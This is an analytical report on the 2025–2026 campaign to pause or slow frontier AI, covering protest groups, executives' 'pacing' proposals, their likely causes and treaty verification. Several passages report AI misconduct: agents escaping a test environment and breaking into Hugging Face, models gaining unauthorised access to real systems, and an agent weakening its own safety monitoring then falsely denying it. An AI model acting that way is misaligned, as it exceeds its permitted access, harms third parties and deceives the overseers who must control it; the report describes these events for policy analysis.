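StopAI, a small group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with StopAI. The group said it remained committed to nonviolence.

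ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators rather than depending on crowds. Its staff brief them individually about the risk of extinction, then ask them to publicly support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had done so by December 2025. Hesitant legislators can see from a public list how many of their colleagues already agree. In September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

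The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a coalition of left and right. In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming (Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026)). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also announced a five-state advertising campaign of up to $8 million, more than 13 times PauseAI's total budget since 2023.

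The coalition gave politicians an audience for stronger demands. At its Pro-Human Assembly in mid-September, Representative Greg Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, about a week before he and Bernie Sanders unveiled their bill (Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026)). By early September, 340,000 people had signed a petition supporting the declaration, against a target of one million. But the petition page, Ekō's *The Human Statement*, asks for AI that people can understand, guide and override, and many people who want that may not want a pause.

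Humans First describes itself as a grassroots conservative group. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party and organised the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She called a national day of protest for 18 July 2026 against data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them" (Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). In October the group published an "America First" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

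Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched Irreplaceable, a campaign from the other side of American politics, in August 2026. It adopted the slogan "Freeze AI Now" and called a national walkout for 20 October. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses for a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set rules (KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026)).

A former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion set up a newer British group, Pull the Plug, in late 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*

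### Crowds and money

Protests against AI in Britain have grown since 2023, when only two people attended PauseAI's first protest there, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led the country's largest AI protest up to that time, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

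Five days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a software industry conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The turnout was small even though AI was getting heavy news coverage.

The November march in London was bigger. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that mostly young marchers walked from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same attendance and describes a December march that Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI's Swedish chapter held a rally in Stockholm on the day of the December march (Techkoll, *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen*, 2026).

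| Date in 2026 | Place | Main demand | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | London | Slow down | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, by the organisers' count | Transformer |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Dreamforce | Stop the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | Freeze AI development | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | London | Pause the most advanced AI | About 1,000 | Ciudad CCS |
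| 5 December | London | Regulate AI | Hundreds | Mills |
| 5 December | Stockholm | Pause the most advanced AI | Several hundred | Techkoll |

The October figure covers only one of the 50 places where people walked out. If two dozen was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationally, but crowds elsewhere may have been larger. The London crowd roughly tripled between February and November, but the New York rally for a nuclear freeze in June 1982 was at least 750 times larger than the London one in November.

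Many more people support the campaigns online. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction. Even if only 20,000 signed up, and they included everyone who marched in November, just one in twenty marched. Attendance is a better measure than sign-ups of how many people will give up a Saturday for the cause, but it leaves out supporters who live far from London or prefer to write to their MP.

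The campaigns' opponents have far more money. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a political fund that supports the industry, had about $50 million in August 2026, more than 80 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group's campaign for data centres would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. European campaigners against GM crops also faced a rich industry, but they could put pressure on supermarkets.

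### Does asking for a pause help?

A common defence of the pause demand is that it makes regulation look moderate. Survey experiments offer some evidence for this, though the group making the radical demand tends to lose support.

Da Rui and Fournes, who set out PauseAI's argument, leave stretching the Overton window to more radical activists and want PauseAI's protests to look mainstream. They say a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", because people will not rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. In their view, voters who have organised around that demand can also support weaker safety laws.

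Da Rui and Fournes think legislators lack a political reason to act more than they lack good arguments. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them she agreed with their position but needed more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who can keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but not if they lose it alone. A visible movement makes it safer for a politician to take a position early.

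The same conference may be an example of a radical demand leading to a milder proposal. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending an EU code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability levels. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference for his proposal, but Benifei was already an expert on AI regulation and might have suggested it anyway.

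PauseAI's most concrete result came from a demand much more modest than a pause. In 2025 its British chapter wrote an open letter to Hassabis, signed by 60 policymakers, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on safety testing. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing does not prove that the letter caused the change, but the request was specific, and the company could grant it without giving up any revenue, whereas a pause would cost it a great deal.

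Critics worry that demanding a pause will damage the whole field's credibility. Policy specialists need officials to take them seriously, and those who want compulsory testing may not want to explain why an ally wants to stop the industry. When the AI Policy Institute made American voters choose between safety guardrails and a temporary ban, a majority preferred guardrails. PauseAI recognises that people may see it as opposing all technology, or as asking the West to stop while China continues.

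Opponents have used such attacks. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026) mocked protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. Softer demands do not seem to protect a group, so dropping the word "pause" would probably not end such criticism. Humans First campaigns mainly on data centres and guardrails, yet Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that critics accuse it of being a fake grassroots organisation aligned with the left. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asks whether effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI, were really behind it.

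Elmore thinks experts underestimate what campaigns can do because people forget how much opinion has already changed. When she started organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible, technically and politically. They thought extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. She argues that people remember their views relative to those around them, for example as "more progressive than average". When the average shifts, they compare themselves with the new one and conclude that they always agreed with it.

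Elmore has stronger evidence that the debate has changed than that policy has. She points out that Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". The change is striking, but Romney had left the Senate and no longer risked losing an election. Elmore also describes the White House's use of export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable as a partial pause, but restricting access to a finished model does not stop anyone from training the next one. The Berkeley experts were wrong about how far the idea of a pause could enter political debate, but they have not yet been proved wrong about whether a government would adopt one.

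Elmore compares a pause with gay marriage and civil rights. Many people once thought civil unions should be enough for gay couples, but campaigners went on to win marriage. Both causes succeeded, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze despite huge crowds and majority support.

The animal welfare movement is a less encouraging comparison for advocates of a pause. Some animal advocates want to abolish animal farming and fear that better conditions will make people more comfortable eating eggs. Others press companies to buy only cage-free eggs. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, while the share of vegetarians in Gallup's surveys hardly changed. On this evidence, a modest demand on companies can achieve much more than asking everyone to change how they live.

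The comparison depends on whether partial measures bring partial benefits. A hen outside a cage is better off even if farming continues. Safety tests would also be worthwhile if they made a disaster less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, tests that only delay it by a few months would achieve very little. Much of the dispute about tactics therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

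### Supporters with different worries

At the London march in February, Fournes told the crowd that people worried about safety, labour, art and democracy had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Transformer reported that many marchers had concerns other than extinction. They often mentioned the water and electricity that data centres use. One member of a group of picture-book authors and illustrators had made a flag that said "AI is the thief of everything", and a musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses.

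Some PauseAI volunteers are much more enthusiastic about AI. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had hoped to help extend human life, sees great potential in AI but has suspended her degree because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years (Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*). In a reply to da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

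Military AI could attract more people to the campaigns. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Yet the February marchers whom Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, even though it had dominated the news that week.

These people can march together but would want different laws. A halt to training would not compensate an illustrator whose work developers have already used. Cleaner power for data centres might satisfy some environmental campaigners without slowing AI, and a treaty against autonomous weapons could leave companies free to build more capable civilian models. A government could divide the coalition by granting one of these demands that is easier to meet than a pause. The nuclear freeze campaign avoided some of this division by keeping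 its proposal narrow.

PauseAI tries to do the same with its message. National chapters agree to common positions, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes say they will not associate with general opposition to AI, partly because they fear violence at its fringes. But PauseAI also needs many supporters. It led the February march with groups that focus on present harms, and it has run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" to attract people worried about work. Da Rui and Fournes report that such people came to support a pause on their own at the discussion after the march, although people who stay for a discussion PauseAI helped organise are probably easier to persuade than most.

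In the autumn the two London groups held separate marches, two weeks apart. In its invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage as reasons to come, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation. The invitation doesn't mention extinction or a pause. Counting everyone who marches against AI as a supporter of a pause would therefore exaggerate the size of the pause movement.

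In the United States, the coalition also has to cross party lines. Kremer shares PauseAI's main fear and has said that AI could wipe people out (The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING*). When Humans First helped organise a protest against CoreWeave's planned data centre, some progressives wrote to the local organiser because they were uneasy about the group's politics. The organiser, who said she was neither left nor right, tried to keep attention on CoreWeave (Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*). The protesters could cooperate because they all opposed the same building. A bill to pause AI would give them much more to disagree about, including which systems it should cover and when it should end.

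## How insiders and accidents brought a slowdown into the mainstream

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had broken into another company's computers during a test. On 8 September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. Four days later, after campaigners had been asking for a pause for more than three years, the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another.

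### Why accidents and insiders are hard to dismiss

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem. Afterwards, sceptics can no longer say that the danger is purely imaginary. But if an accident does little damage, the company responsible can call it a bug while campaigners call it a warning of catastrophe, and most politicians cannot judge who is right.

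The people who build the technology can judge it better than outsiders because they have seen things outsiders have not. They also usually lose money or friends by criticising an employer, so it is hard to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to technology. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took biologists' caution as an admission that gene splicing was dangerous.

A single insider may still persuade people more than the evidence justifies. For example, a company might have 2,000 employees, each with a 1% chance of resigning in alarm if the technology is seriously dangerous and a 0.1% chance if it is not. If a legislator who thinks there is a 5% chance of serious danger meets someone who resigned, and treats him as a randomly chosen employee, the tenfold difference raises her estimate to about 34%. But there is an 86% chance that at least one employee would resign in alarm even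 if the technology were not seriously dangerous, so learning that someone did should raise her estimate only to about 6%. She would learn more by finding out how many of his colleagues agree with him, especially those who have stayed.

### The summer incidents

People at the leading companies were discussing a slowdown before anything went publicly wrong. In March, Carlsmith (2026) argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. Most of the other early dates in the table come from The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* and Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

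| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | An Anthropic employee argues for the ability to restrain AI development |
| Early June | Anthropic calls for slowing or suspending development |
| Mid-July | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace development |
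| Late July | Sam Altman of OpenAI says developers may need to slow down voluntarily |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slowdown, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree |

During a test, OpenAI's agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic also announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The two announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards (Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers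 of AI development* (2026)).

Altman described the break-in as the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared about a week later. Its stated concern is that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Huxiu calls the break-in the trigger for the statement, which does not mention it, though the incident may have encouraged people to sign.

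Most signatories of the 2023 open letter had been outsiders. This time Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement from their official accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his objections the same day, arguing that talk of doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous.

On 29 July, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described staff as urging the government to slow AI development, but in their statement they asked only for the means to slow it later.

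### A resignation and a reply

Coxon, who was 27, announced his departure in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

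Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon could answer this better than most because, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing that company of recklessness was unlikely to raise their value.

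His accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. He told Mills he feared that the pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners, but said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

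The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence safe. The percentage was a personal estimate that nobody can check. Even so, his reply was probably better evidence than the resignation, because he was responsible for the work he was describing and still had a job to lose.

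Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024 (paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*). View counts include repeat views and people who scrolled past, but such a large difference must mean that far more people heard about Coxon.

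Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also quotes a senior Democrat on one committee who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually undermine their own credibility. On 11 September, a letter urged the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess because of the warnings (Solender (2026), in *Scoop*).

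### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

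He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
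- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

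Amodei was not asking for a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the pause campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

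The three steps do not specify how fast AI should improve or when the slowdown should begin. The only step Anthropic took on its own, admitting evaluators, does not slow anything by itself. The company had already said that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in the lead but achieve little else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes that passage and doubts that the proposed measures match the danger.

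Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he also says that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. If that lead were eight months, the companies could gain at most eight months on their own, which is less than even the one year he mentions. Any further time would depend on an agreement with China.

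Musk replied an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis was more guarded, saying the direction was correct but the details needed working through (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He now wanted legislation covering risk assessments, audits, evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well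 if everyone does their job. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a "fragile consensus" in favour of pacing even though nobody knows what it would mean in practice. The vagueness probably made it easier for four competitors to agree.

### Did campaigns, insiders or accidents cause the shift?

In 2026, executives endorsed a slowdown, and many legislators began to treat the danger as urgent. These changes may have had different causes.

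Campaigners had helped prepare for both. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a survey from October 2025 in which a majority already thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The letter asking laboratories to negotiate a "pacing framework" appeared four days before Coxon resigned, and Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause. When Congress suddenly wanted proposals, one of the most drastic was nearly ready, as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

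The demand for a pause had been public since March 2023, so campaigning does not explain the timing. Amodei did not present himself as a convert to the campaigners' case, and he still thought their original demand was wrong. PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, also gave the credit to other people. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he told supporters that events since the resignation had blown the Overton window "as wide open as it is likely to get". He had good reason to claim the success for his own movement, so this is fairly good evidence that the campaign did not open the window itself.

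Campaigners may have influenced the insiders earlier, in ways that are hard to trace. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which a non-profit organised. But many people in the industry already worried about extinction, so the signatures do not show that anyone had persuaded the three men.

The evidence that insiders moved Congress is much stronger. Legislators responded to Coxon by name, and Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, credits Coxon's resignation with moving the British Parliament as well. The resignation probably also affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which came out four days later. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

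Yet the resignation cannot have prompted the executives' position, because Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June, and Amodei and Altman had both spoken up in July. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply to the essay, in which he says that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The 1,100 employees who signed a statement in July are more likely than Coxon to have influenced the executives, since Amodei took his title from a phrase in that statement.

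Leike's resignation is another problem for this explanation. He was more senior than Coxon and also accused a leading company of neglecting safety, but his departure in 2024 did not lead to a slowdown. Something must have made people more receptive by 2026, and the incidents are an obvious candidate. Amodei cited the break-in as one of his two reasons, and Coxon told Mills that recent incidents had made the danger evident. By 10 September, senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about Hugging Face.

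The seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the panic in Congress suggest that the incidents would not have been enough without Coxon. But Congress was in recess until 14 September (eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026)), which weakens this evidence. Senators might have made more of the break-in when they returned, and further incidents could have prompted a similar response later in the year.

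The incidents do not explain why Carlsmith, Anthropic and Hassabis called for restraint before OpenAI's disclosure. Those calls fit better with Amodei's first reason, which the employees also gave in July, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A fourth explanation, which requires neither a campaign nor an accident, is that people who build AI may have become more worried because the technology was improving faster than they expected.

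It may also be a mistake to divide the credit between the causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the executives agreeing by mid-September was 5% with neither the break-in nor the resignation, 30% with only the break-in, 15% with only the resignation and 80% with both. Taking away the resignation would then reduce the chance by 50 percentage points, and taking away the break-in would reduce it by 65. These add up to 115 points, although both events together raised the chance by only 75, because each made the other more effective and that part of the effect is counted twice. This kind of interaction is plausible because the break-in made Coxon's warning more believable and Coxon told a large audience why the break-in mattered.

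On the available evidence, faster progress and the break-in probably did most to change the executives' position. The resignation got Congress's attention and may have brought the executives' announcement forward. Campaigners influenced legislators' options more than the companies' decision to speak.

### The case for doubting the executives' motives

The account so far takes the executives' stated reasons at face value. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, told the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies may be sincere, but argues that extra time would also help them strategically.

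Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is genuinely worried but puts commercial ambition first. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

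Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no such backing. If she had the same skills as the staff but earned a fifth as much, she would probably eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to act as a check on the energy company Enron.

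These are good objections to the plan, but they do not show that the executives were insincere. In an interview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI gave up something valuable by waiting, though a company might have other reasons to postpone a share sale. Musk's endorsement also weakens the theory that the leader wanted to freeze the race, since his company was not leading it. Commercial motives existed in 2023 too, so they cannot by themselves explain why the executives changed their position three years later.

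Fear of regulation could explain the timing better. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others, and that Sanders's pause was the more extreme alternative. If so, the demand for a pause helped make a slowdown acceptable, because executives endorsed the milder measure to head off the stronger one. Under this cynical explanation, campaigners had more influence than under the executives' own account.

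### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal documents would help most. Historians know how seriously the Reagan White House took the nuclear freeze because they can read what officials wrote to one another. Drafts of Amodei's essay would show whether he began it before 8 September, and emails might show whether executives were discussing the break-in, their staff or the prospect of legislation. Records of OpenAI's discussions "in recent weeks" would be just as useful.

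Researchers could collect every public statement legislators made about AI from June to September and record which event each one mentions. They could then compare members whom campaigners had briefed before the resignation with similar members who had not been briefed. If the briefed members responded sooner or made stronger demands, that would be evidence that the campaigns influenced them. The comparison would have to allow for members' earlier interest in AI, because campaigners are more likely to get meetings with people who already care.

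Daily data on searches and news coverage could separate the effects of the break-in, the employees' statement, the resignation and the essay, because they happened on different dates. The view counts for Coxon's posts cover only one of the four. If searches about AI and extinction began rising in late July, the incidents would be the more likely cause, but if they stayed flat until 8 September, Coxon would be.

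Comparing countries could also show the effect of earlier campaigning. News of the resignation reached most of the world at about the same time, but campaigners had spent years briefing politicians in Britain and had done much less in many other places. If politicians responded more strongly where campaigns were well established, even among countries with similar AI industries and news coverage, the earlier campaigning probably mattered.

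A survey experiment could test the mechanism more directly. Researchers could show people the same warning from either a campaigner or a former employee, with or without a description of the break-in. Comparing the four groups would show whether insiders and accidents are more persuasive together. It would not show why four executives changed their position. Most of the evidence about that is available only to them and their colleagues.

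## What separates a debated pause from an adopted one

On 13 September 2026, the day after four AI executives endorsed a slower pace of development, reporters asked President Trump about it, and he replied that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but complained that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". By December the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI accidents, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, but no government had required a company to stop or slow its training.

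### The fear of losing to China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the usual case against a pause two days after Trump spoke. He said companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that Trump had called the issue a "hoax".

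China's government gave Johnson some reason to think it would carry on. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" on 14 September. A consultant told Forlini that China's leader, Xi Jinping, did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought Dario Amodei was trying to keep a shrinking lead.

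American politicians fear that a slowdown would give away their country's lead, while critics in China suspect that it would preserve that lead. Both could be right, because they have different slowdowns in mind. China would catch up if the United States stopped alone, but if both countries stopped at the same time, whichever was ahead would stay ahead.

How safely America could pause alone depends partly on the size of its lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). That month the US government also began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot,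 a Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Restrictions like these would make it safer for America to slow down alone, but they also make China less likely to cooperate. Forlini's consultant said Xi was already unhappy with American attempts to contain Chinese technology.

Bernie Sanders answers the China argument by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Whether Trump and Xi could do the same depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, staying level at 50, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If both sides halt, it gets 50. If it secretly carries on while the other side halts, and thinks its own AI has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, it expects 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*. That is more than 50 if *q* is below about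 4.5%.

With these invented values, a government that accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would keep to a mutual halt even without inspectors, as long as it trusted the other side to do the same. One that thought the danger was a hoax would cheat if it could. Persuading leaders that the risk is real therefore makes an agreement more stable, as well as more likely. Inspections are still necessary because neither side can be sure what the other believes.

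Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the two governments began an official dialogue on AI but did not resolve their competition over technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

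A channel for reporting accidents might lead to limits on AI development, but it imposes none itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty, but they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini before the summit that the United States and China had not yet agreed even on which AI models to test or how to test them.

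### What inspectors would have to detect

A mutual limit needs a quantity that outsiders can measure. Computing power is the obvious choice because large training runs use thousands of specialised chips. If a treaty forbade training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run at that limit would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding that many chips in one place, since they need a large building and a lot of electricity.

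The problem would get harder every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. After one year at that rate, a developer could reach the same capability by running 5,000 chips for 96 days. After two years, about 830 chips would be enough. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller installations.

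Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. It could therefore have trained them legally under the imaginary treaty's limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

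A treaty could limit capability instead, but inspectors would then have to test the models, which companies and governments want to keep secret. They would also have to watch what happens after training. Amodei particularly wants to limit how fast AI improves itself, but a company could use the same chips to serve customers during the day and run automated research at night. The two would look much the same from outside the building, so telling them apart would probably take monitoring equipment on the chips or inspectors inside the data centre.

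Counting chips might still let inspectors limit the overall pace of research, even if they missed some training runs. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a country with few undeclared chips could not run many secret experiments.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the bill was announced, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the bill's broad definition of superintelligence might cover a product already on sale.

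The ban also covers what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Some existing systems may have them. OpenAI reported in October that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. A regulator would have to decide how much deception makes a system illegal.

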